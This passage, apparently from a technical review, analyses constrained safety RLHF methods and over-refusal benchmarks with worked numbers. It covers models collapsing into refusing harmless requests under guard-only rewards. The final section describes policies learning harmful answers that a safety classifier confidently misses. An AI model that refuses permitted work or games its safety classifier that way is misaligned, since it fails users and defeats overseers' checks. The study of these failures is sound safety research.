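In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues used a limit of −3, a step size α of 0.04 and a starting λ of 1. With those settings and some invented average costs, three updates go like this:

| Average cost | Amount above the limit | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
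| −5 | −2 | 1.41 | 1.26 |

In the second row, the average response is on the boundary between safe and unsafe, but λ still rises because the limit is stricter than that boundary.

Since λ also appears inside the exponential, it moves slowly when it is small. An average cost 3 points above the limit raises λ by only 1.2% if λ is 0.1, but more than triples it if λ is 10. If λ falls close to zero during a safe stretch of training, it will therefore be slow to rise when harm returns.

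The policy's reward is (h − λC)/(1 + λ), where dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with λ. The KL penalty is not divided, so its weight relative to h − λC increases with λ. Dai and colleagues attach half of the KL coefficient β to the reward and half to the cost. At β = 0.1, the relative weight is therefore 0.05(1 + λ), which is 0.10 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 10. A larger λ thus also requires the policy to stay closer to its starting model.

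### Results from three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Each of the three rounds used newly labelled responses and new reward and cost models. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final policy's. In human comparisons, the final policy's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

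These are large improvements, but they come from the whole process, including the new labels and the researchers' adversarial prompts. To test the multiplier separately, Dai and colleagues trained policies with the reward h − νC at seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the policy with the adjustable multiplier still beat them.

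### What the adjustment adds to a fixed weight

The result is a little surprising, because in theory a fixed weight can do just as well. Suppose training reaches the best policy that meets the limit, and λ settles at λ\*. With a KL penalty of strength β, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{h(x,y) - \lambda^* C(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is also the best policy for a fixed weight of ν = λ\*. The constraint doesn't make any new policies available.

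Adjusting the weight can still save work by finding λ\* in one run instead of a sweep. It also helps when the scores change. If a retrained reward model spread its scores twice as widely, the old ν would penalise harm about half as much relative to reward, whereas λ would rise to compensate. Real training also stops well short of the optimum, so a weight that starts high and falls later may lead to a different policy from a constant one.

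The developer has to choose a limit instead of a weight, and this choice can matter just as much. In the cleaning-products example, let the cost be the logit of p, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The full answer then costs 2.20, the partial answer −1.39 and the refusal −3.89. Without a KL penalty, the policies with the highest average h under three different limits are:

| Limit on average cost | Best policy | λ\* |
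|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full answer 39% of the time, partial answer 61% | 0.84 |
| −1.39 | Partial answer every time | 0.84 to 1.60 |
| −3 | Partial answer 36% of the time, refusal 64% | 1.60 |

A limit of 0 lets the policy give out the toxic-gas recipe 39% of the time, even though zero is the boundary of safety. A limit of −3 makes it refuse most of the time. With the false alarm, the best policy at a limit of 0 gives the recipe 64% of the time and refuses otherwise, because a limit on an average has the same convex-hull problem as a weighted sum.

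The first row also shows why the updates may not settle. When λ is just below 0.84, the full answer has the highest reward, so the policy moves towards it, the average cost rises and λ goes up. Just above 0.84, the partial answer has the highest reward, so the cost drops and λ comes down. The policies meet the limit on average over many updates, but the last one might not. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* and add that developers can't get around it by averaging the parameters of a large model. A KL penalty and small steps reduce the swings. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to get a guarantee for the final policy.

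The seven-weight sweep shows that trying a few round numbers is a poor way to find ν, but it doesn't show how much of Safe RLHF's advantage comes from changing λ during training. The weights are fairly far apart, so a better one could lie between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5. The formula for the fixed-weight reward also lacks the division by 1 + ν. If β was the same in all the runs, policies with large fixed weights were restrained much less than they would be under Safe RLHF at the same λ, which could account for some of their over-optimisation. A more direct test would train a new policy with the weight fixed from the start at the value where λ settled in a Safe RLHF run, using the same division. If the new policy did worse, the difference could be attributed to changing the weight during training.

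### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits average harm, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. If one response has a harm score of −3 and another has a score of 2, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024).

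To demonstrate this, they chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little further progress on these prompts, as expected, because λ falls when the average cost is below the limit. In their training logs from five runs with different random seeds, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under their own method.

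That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only costs above zero:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[h(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The responses with costs of −3 and 2 now count as 0 and 2. Their average is 1, so the penalty rises. After each batch, RePO adds a multiple of this average to λ, up to a maximum, and never lowers it. A language model always assigns some probability to harmful text, so λ should reach the maximum if training lasts long enough. RePO is then a fixed-weight method with a different cost function.

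Changing the cost may matter more than changing how λ moves. Under RePO, a refusal gets no extra reward for being safer than an answer that is already safe. In the cleaning-products example, the partial answer therefore has the highest reward at every λ above 1.37. Even when the false alarm raises its cost to 0.41, the partial answer still has the highest reward for λ between about 1.7 and 9.9. Above that range, the refusal has the highest reward. The maximum λ in Peng and colleagues' Alpaca run was 15, so persistent false alarms could still teach the policy to refuse.

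They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, without reinforcement learning. The first three columns of results use Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The last column gives the share of responses that GPT-4o rated safe, mostly on different prompts.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Cost at or below 0 | Safe by GPT-4o |
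|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

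RePO has the largest share of safe responses for both models, and its lead over Safe RLHF is wider when judged by GPT-4o, which was not used in the reward. Safe RLHF's average score of −12.50 on Alpaca-7B looks extremely safe, but it obscures a good deal of harm, since more than 9% of the responses score above zero.

That average also suggests that the multiplier did not lead to the most helpful policy within the limit. The Alpaca row is for a policy that Dai and colleagues released, apparently from their first round, when the limit was 0. Its average cost was 12.5 points below that limit, and its helpfulness had fallen. Using the original Alpaca-7B two-thirds of the time and the released policy for the rest would give an average cost of about 0 on these prompts and reduce helpfulness by only 0.24, though this mixture would be far more harmful than the released policy. The released policy's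 safety therefore seems to owe more to how training went than to the constraint.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of that alone. For RePO, they multiplied the reward by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and by 0.05 for Llama but left the cost unscaled. They list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. The two Llama policies also had different learning rates. Part of RePO's extra safety could therefore come from a heavier effective weight on harm, although that alone wouldn't explain why helpfulness was higher too.

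Another remedy is to limit the average of p instead of the average of C. In an average of C, a refusal with a cost of −12 offsets six harmful answers with a cost of 2. The logistic function converts these costs to a p of almost 0 for the refusal and 0.88 for each harmful answer. With a limit of 0.05 on average p, the policy can give such an answer at most about once in 18 responses, however safe the others are. If p is well calibrated, the limit is a maximum rate of harm, which is easier for a developer to choose than a limit of −3 on an arbitrary scale.

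### Fixed penalties and confidence bounds

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), the method of Pandit and colleagues, uses a cost of this kind. Their cost model is a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. They also drop the adjustable multiplier and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \ell,\; 0\big)$$

with a fixed λ. This works like a gate on the whole policy. While the average cost is within the limit, only helpfulness counts, and once the average goes over, the penalty applies at full strength. RePO takes the maximum for each response, but CS-RLHF takes it after averaging, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average. They argue that enforcing it for every response would make training brittle.

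They prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by very little if λ is large enough. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, that is still ten percentage points, and reducing it to one point would require a λ of 1,000. In practice, they tried several values and picked a moderate one, so the theorem guarantees little about the policies they trained. The developer still has to choose a weight by experiment.

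People compared the answers of CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. They judged CS-RLHF's answer more harmless in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, and more helpful in 602 and 503, respectively. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but those ratings came from CS-RLHF's own cost model. The two methods differ in both their cost model and their objective, so the results don't show that a fixed penalty works better than an adjustable multiplier.

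The cost model may well be the more important change. The original cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF as safe, while people confirmed that at least 714 were. One of the responses it rated unsafe told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the comparisons in its training outweigh the safe/unsafe labels, since five responses yield ten pairs but only five labels. This explanation is doubtful because the published loss counts both responses' labels in every pair, giving twenty label terms for ten comparisons. Whatever the cause, a limit on average cost can't work properly if the cost model flags most of the harmless answers on the prompts that matter.

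Pandit and colleagues' success with a classifier seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a plain classifier makes a poor cost signal. Dai and colleagues ran the cleaner test, since they replaced only the cost signal. But Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on 2,500 selected examples, including jailbreaks and harmless answers with alarming words, and these better examples may have made up for the lack of comparison data.

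**Allowing for sampling error.** A policy can also meet the limit by luck, because training estimates the average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. Afterwards it measures the costs of the policy's responses to those prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

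$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \, \frac{s_C}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of responses, $s_C$ is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution for an allowed failure rate δ. If U is above the limit, the method returns no policy, and the developer can keep the old one.

Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 0 and δ is 10%. With 1,000 responses, U is −0.30 and the policy passes. With only 100, U is 0.15 and it fails. To make passing more likely, HC-RLHF trains with λ on a pessimistic version of the constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

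In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate policy passed the final test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a bad one. In single runs at five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers more often, with 55 wins and 30 losses for helpfulness and 46 wins and 29 losses for harmlessness.

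The guarantee covers the average cost on prompts like those in the test, so it allows harmful answers if safer ones offset them. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that fix its zero point, so a policy can pass with an average cost below 0 even if many of its responses are harmful. The statistical test would be more useful with a calibrated p, or with human labels on the held-out responses.

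RAD, a later method from the same group, constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). This addresses the offsetting problem more directly.

### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a training loop that adjusts the policy and λ together. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids much of this by training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Several methods add a safety constraint to DPO.

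SACPO relies on the fact that the formula for the best constrained policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \Big[\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{h(x,y)/\beta}\Big] \, e^{-C(x,y)/(\beta/\lambda)}.$$

The part in brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone. Multiplying it by the last factor is equivalent to training that policy again for harmlessness, with a KL penalty of strength β/λ. A developer can therefore run DPO twice, on different comparisons and with different penalties, and in theory the order makes no difference.

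The developer has to choose λ in advance, however. For Llama 3.2, Peng and colleagues reused published settings of β = 0.05 and β/λ = 0.0125, which imply λ = 4. The resulting policy had an average cost of 4.12, well above zero, and only 53.7% of its responses met the limit. An adjustable multiplier is useful because a weight chosen for one model may be far too small for another.

Constrained DPO adjusts λ but has to run DPO again after each change, as *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* points out. SafeDPO instead turns the constrained problem into a single supervised-learning task.

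*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes LARA, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. In principle, a developer could change the limit without retraining. However, LARA requires extra processing for every answer, and the underlying model remains as harmful as before if someone runs it without LARA.

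### Limiting how far each score can rise

Constraints can also guard against over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe that each component of a composite reward is a useful guide only up to a point, like the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while limiting harm, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues aim each component at the value where it stops being informative.

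Multipliers again serve as the weights. Suppose the preference score is a good guide only up to an average of 6. When the average is 4, the score's weight is positive, so training pushes the score up. The weight shrinks as the average approaches 6, and past 6 it can turn negative and push the score back down. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method, explains that the original keeps each multiplier between −1 and 1 with a smooth squashing function. The reimplementation clips the values instead, because the smooth version left the weights high for too long after the scores had reached their targets.

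The hard part is finding the targets. The reimplementation trained policies to maximise the reward model's score without a KL penalty, then plotted that score against a gold model's to see where the two diverged. With several components, the targets also depend on one another. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between component scores strongly affects where over-optimisation begins, so a target measured for one score alone may be wrong once training combines it with others. They also developed a method that searches for the targets during a single training run.

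In a composite of h and p, the same idea would mean that training stops lowering p once lower values no longer reflect safer responses. Safe RLHF does something similar when λ falls after the policy meets its limit, but that limit is a choice about acceptable harm, not an estimate of where the cost model becomes unreliable. A limit of −3 could lie on either side of that point. A developer would need human labels or a reference judge to find out which, because the cost model's scores will keep improving in either case.

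## Refusing too much

For most of the risk scores described so far, the easiest way for a policy to be rated safe is to refuse. A refusal is short, so it contains little that a classifier could flag, and the same sentence works on every prompt, so the policy can produce it without interpreting the request. Guards almost never flag refusals, because they are defined to detect unsafe content. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal to answer a harmless question is safe content, so Llama Guard 3 correctly labels it "safe" and misses the over-refusal.

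A safety guard is more likely to penalize a careful answer than a refusal. Suppose it passes 99.9% of refusals and 95% of careful answers. If the guard's verdict is the whole reward, the policy gets no credit for helpfulness to offset the difference, and training will steadily replace careful answers with refusals. A perfect guard would only reduce the problem, because a policy that tries to answer will sometimes make real mistakes that it could have avoided by refusing.

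Refusal probably also spreads from one prompt to others, since refusals tend to begin alike. Wang and colleagues, who trained models to look up safety rules, cite evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An update that makes "I'm sorry" more likely after one prompt may well make it more likely after others, including harmless ones.

### Measuring over-refusal

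A guard's safety verdicts don't measure over-refusal, so researchers count how often a model declines harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such prompts, written by hand in ten groups of 25. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others ask about violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, usually with only a few words changed, to catch models that answer everything.

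They sorted responses by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%. An early Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) built a larger and harder test by automating the writing of prompts. A lightly moderated language model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one into five that should be harmless but still sound alarming. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The test has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had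 refused, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

The automatic labels are good, but in a comparison with human experts, the three-model vote passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are toxic. That would be around 1,450 prompts out of 80,000, more than the whole hard subset contains. The hard subset is made up of prompts that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so the labelling errors could be concentrated there. Some refusals in that subset may therefore be correct.

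Across 32 models from 2024 or earlier, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports a similar correlation of 0.836. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on its safety test but complied with only 78–84% of its harmless prompts. XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with SSP-Bench's measure of over-refusal, so they are a poor predictor of how a model will do on it.

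Both of the older tests use single prompts, so they don't show how a model behaves when earlier messages make the user's purpose clear. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds multi-turn scenarios. An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups of people. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes uneven refusals in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Standard bias tests miss these refusals because they score only the content of answers. In one of the paper's comparisons, which involves prompts about North Koreans, a concern about sanctions might explain the refusals better than bias.

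Counting refusals is error-prone. A common shortcut is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues found that this method counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". In tests of recent models, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found errors in both directions. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from two model judges, and 7.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

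Some refusals come from a classifier run by the provider rather than from the model. On OR-Bench's hard subset, such a classifier blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Changing the training reward could affect only the model's own refusals, which were about a quarter of the total.

### Training Qwen3-4B with a guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much a policy can come to rely on refusing when its reward measures only safety. The Qwen team trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer directly or reason first, on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. One version received a guard-only reward, which was 1 if Qwen3Guard rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other received the hybrid reward, which adds a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model,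 rated safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals.

| Mode and reward | Safe, WildGuard | Safe, Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% | 19.5% | 42.0% |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.2% | 40.8% |
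| Thinking, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 65.6% | 55.9% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% | 66.3% | 53.1% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 63.5% | 51.2% |

The guard-only policy reached almost perfect safety by refusing nearly everything in the test. A developer who looked only at ability benchmarks could easily have missed this. The policy's scores on AIME (mathematics) and GPQA (science) hardly moved in non-thinking mode, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses ordinary user requests, fell by one point. The refusals apparently didn't spread to prompts that look nothing like WildJailbreak's.

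The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but the Qwen team reports only one refusal rate, 96.6%. If that rate covers the whole set, the policy refused about 2,135 prompts. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 134 of the harmless ones, or 64%. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal.

The low rate for the hybrid policy is also ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-4B on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, it refused none of them, so its 12.9% refusal rate in the Qwen team's test probably comes almost entirely from harmful requests. The drop to 5.3% would then mean that the hybrid policy more often gives harmful requests a safe answer, as its reward encourages, and not that over-refusal fell, since there was hardly any to begin with. The experiment gives good evidence that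 the hybrid reward prevents a collapse into refusal, but showing how well the policy handles borderline questions would require a test on XSTest or OR-Bench.

Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% of the hybrid policy's responses safe, about 12 points below WildGuard's figure. The two judges already differed by 17 points before training, so this gap alone isn't a sign that the policy learned to exploit the guard. But the share of responses rated unsafe fell proportionally much more with WildGuard, from 35.3% to 1.9%, than with Qwen3-235B, from 52.5% to 13.5%. The remaining 13.5% could be borderline content that the larger model judges more strictly, or harmful answers that both smaller guards miss. Only human labels on those responses could show which.

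The hybrid reward may also have made the model somewhat less capable. In thinking mode, its score fell by 4.7 points on GPQA and 2.1 on AIME, although differences of this size can be noise on small tests. The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the refusal penalty or the helpfulness score did more to prevent the collapse.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is **a penalty for refusing**, which needs only a classifier that recognises refusals. On WildGuard's test set, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 98.4% of refusals, but only 83.3% of the responses it labelled as refusals were refusals. About one flag in six would therefore penalise an answer that didn't refuse, perhaps one that helped but included a warning. The penalty also increases exposure to harm that the guard misses.

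**A helpfulness score on harmless prompts.** If the training set includes harmless prompts and the reward for them depends on how useful the answer is, a policy that always refuses earns less reward on them. Training on these prompts takes time, and it may not stop the policy from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. For example, a policy can learn to write poems and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

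The best choice of harmless prompts depends on why models refuse them. Röttger and colleagues blame oversensitivity to words such as "kill", which probably appeared mostly in harmful prompts during safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem to pretraining, where a model learns to treat toxic and seemingly toxic prompts as similar, so training it to refuse the toxic ones makes it refuse the others too. These explanations are compatible, but *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies don't explain why models trained on correct labels refuse harmless questions.

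Both explanations suggest using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the parts of harmful prompts that set off refusals and builds harmless training examples to match them. The researchers found that harmless questions closer in meaning to these triggers were more likely to be refused, and that the matched examples reduced over-refusal while keeping strong protection against jailbreaks. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes the boundary that training has to shape as pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, that differ only in what the user wants.

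Adding harmless borderline prompts to the training data can make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a supervised method called STAR-1 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version with all of the method's harmless data had lower average over-refusal (15.2% versus 18.9%), but also lower average safety (84.7% versus 91.2%).

Their own method avoided that loss on the same model. Its reinforcement-learning stage, which rewards safety and compliance separately, used about five borderline prompts for every two harmful ones and cut average over-refusal without lowering safety. But the borderline training prompts came from OR-Bench, and OR-Bench's hard subset was one of the five tests:

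| Over-refusal test | Untrained model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 15.1% | 43.8% | 5.2% |
| XSTest | 3.2% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| OKTest | 5.3% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| WildGuardTest, harmless prompts | 1.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The hard subset accounts for nearly three-quarters of the fall in the average. On the other four tests, the finished model still refuses more often than the untrained one. Borderline prompts clearly help, but they help much more on prompts from the same source as the training data.

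The reward also wasn't enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, without the supervised stage or the rule lookups, the models scored more than ten points lower on safety at all three sizes tested. Mislabelled prompts are another problem with this remedy, because the model is then rewarded for helping with a harmful request.

A reward can give credit for safe partial answers. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary", since a model can often respond without refusing and without giving the harmful details. OpenAI's safe completions use this idea. The approach depends on a generous grader, and a safe alternative can leave the user without an answer. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues count a response as a full refusal if it only suggests something else, such as decorating a piñata when the user asked how to smash one. A policy could therefore earn a good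 reward for a response that XSTest's annotators would count as a failure.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

A model that reasons before answering could in principle work out whether an alarming request is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that current models rarely use their reasoning this way. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The models mostly avoided harmful ideas in their reasoning, and when they did include them, their answers tended to be harmful too.

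Their method, SEAR, trains a model to explore the harmful reading of a request and then return to a safe answer. OpenAI's moderation service scores text for several categories of harm. Let M be the highest of these scores, z the reasoning and y the answer. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(y).$$

The reasoning gets a higher reward the more harmful it is, up to 0.3, and the answer gets a higher reward the safer it is. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a score from GPT-5 mini, which judges whether the response refuses.

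Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards on harmful prompts and applied the sum to the whole output. The answers quickly became about as safe as they could be, so most of the remaining differences in reward came from the reasoning. The reasoning became more and more harmful, and this spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. They then left out any output whose answer already had the highest safety score. The reasoning became less harmful, because safe answers usually follow safe reasoning in the starting model, so training for safe answers also made the reasoning safer.

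An invented pair of outputs shows what a single total does:

| Output | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful reasoning, partly unsafe answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: safe reasoning, safe answer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In a group of two, GRPO gives B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1. Applying these values to the whole output discourages A's exploratory reasoning along with its bad answer. In the final version of SEAR, Kim and Kumar calculate the advantages for reasoning and answer separately. A's reasoning gets +1 and its answer −1, while B's reasoning gets −1 and its answer +1. Training then encourages A's reasoning combined with B's answer, though neither output contained both. In their runs, the harmfulness of the reasoning increased, but not uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

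They compared SEAR with TARS, an earlier method from their group that also trains models to reason about safety but doesn't reward harmful reasoning. Safety was the share of jailbreak attempts that failed, d, and compliance was the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse, c. The prompts for the second measure came from XSTest and two other benchmarks. Kim and Kumar combined the two as $\sqrt{(d^2 + c^2)/2}$:

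| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Summed rewards on the whole output, 1.5 billion | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7 billion | 0.909 |
| TARS as reproduced by Kim and Kumar, 1.5 billion | 0.892 |

With the summed reward, SEAR already had about half of its lead over the reproduced TARS, and separating the rewards added the rest. This way of averaging favors models with uneven safety and compliance scores. A model that blocked every attack but refused every harmless prompt would still score 0.71. One with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both.

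SEAR also held up better when an attacker wrote the first few sentences of its reasoning. Its answers to one set of harmful prompts averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.752 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The same moderation service provided both the training reward and these safety scores, so the policy may have learned to suit that service in particular.

Kim and Kumar trained only a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and larger models may need less encouragement to consider a harmful reading. Results also varied between runs and between stages of the same run, so they averaged the weights of four trained models for both SEAR and the main comparisons. A tenth of the harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, which doesn't directly overlap with the compliance tests, but this borderline data may have contributed to the results.

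The method has another drawback if other people can read the reasoning. In one of the published examples, the model writes several sentences planning how to blackmail someone before it declines to help. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer, and suggest other forms of exploration might work better than following the most harmful path.

### When extra refusals are worth it

Some over-refusal may be deliberate. Röttger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably tolerate it where it makes models much safer on unsafe prompts, because a needless refusal makes a model less helpful but doesn't obviously cause harm. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of XSTest's questions about the private details of fictional characters, and OpenAI may have accepted these refusals to protect real people. A model that refuses to plan a massacre for a television script is also harder to trick with a fictional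 setting.

The argument depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose one in 200 questions of a certain kind is malicious and the model can't tell which. Refusing them all means 199 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If the questions concern dangerous pathogens and one harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, refusing is better. If they concern insults and a harmful answer is only as bad as ten needless refusals, answering is better. A single weight on p can't account for this difference, because p doesn't measure severity. A developer who accepts the argument would need to set a separate weight for each category of harm.

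It also assumes that extra refusals make a model safer. The correlations in OR-Bench and *SSP-Bench* suggest that they often have, but these correlations are across finished models and don't show that a particular model has to refuse more to become safer. Wang and colleagues reduced both kinds of error in the same training stage.

Current models also do not seem to refuse most often where mistakes would be worst. In *SSP-Bench*, average refusal rates on harmless prompts were 16.3% for hate and discrimination and 13.3% for sensitive historical and political topics, but only 3.3% for illegal activities. Harmless prompts may be harder to recognise in some categories. Even so, if developers had chosen refusals by severity, the order would probably be different.

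## Harmful answers that the classifier passes

Refusing lowers a policy's risk score, but a penalty for refusals or a reward for helpfulness offsets some or all of the benefit. The policy can instead give harmful answers that the classifier mistakes for safe ones. It can learn to do this from its own samples, without anyone designing such answers. If it writes eight responses to a harmful request and the classifier misses the harm in one, that response gets a high reward, and training makes similar responses more likely. If that response is also the most helpful of the eight, the preference score raises its reward further above the others.

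The damage depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose the reward is 1 − p, where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is harmful. A harmful response with p = 0.40 earns 0.60, so the policy can still gain up to 0.40 by making it safer. At p = 0.02 it earns 0.98, and the policy can gain at most 0.02. A confident miss is a harmful response that the classifier passes with high confidence. To save money, developers sometimes send only the uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, so confident misses never reach it.

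### Share and amount

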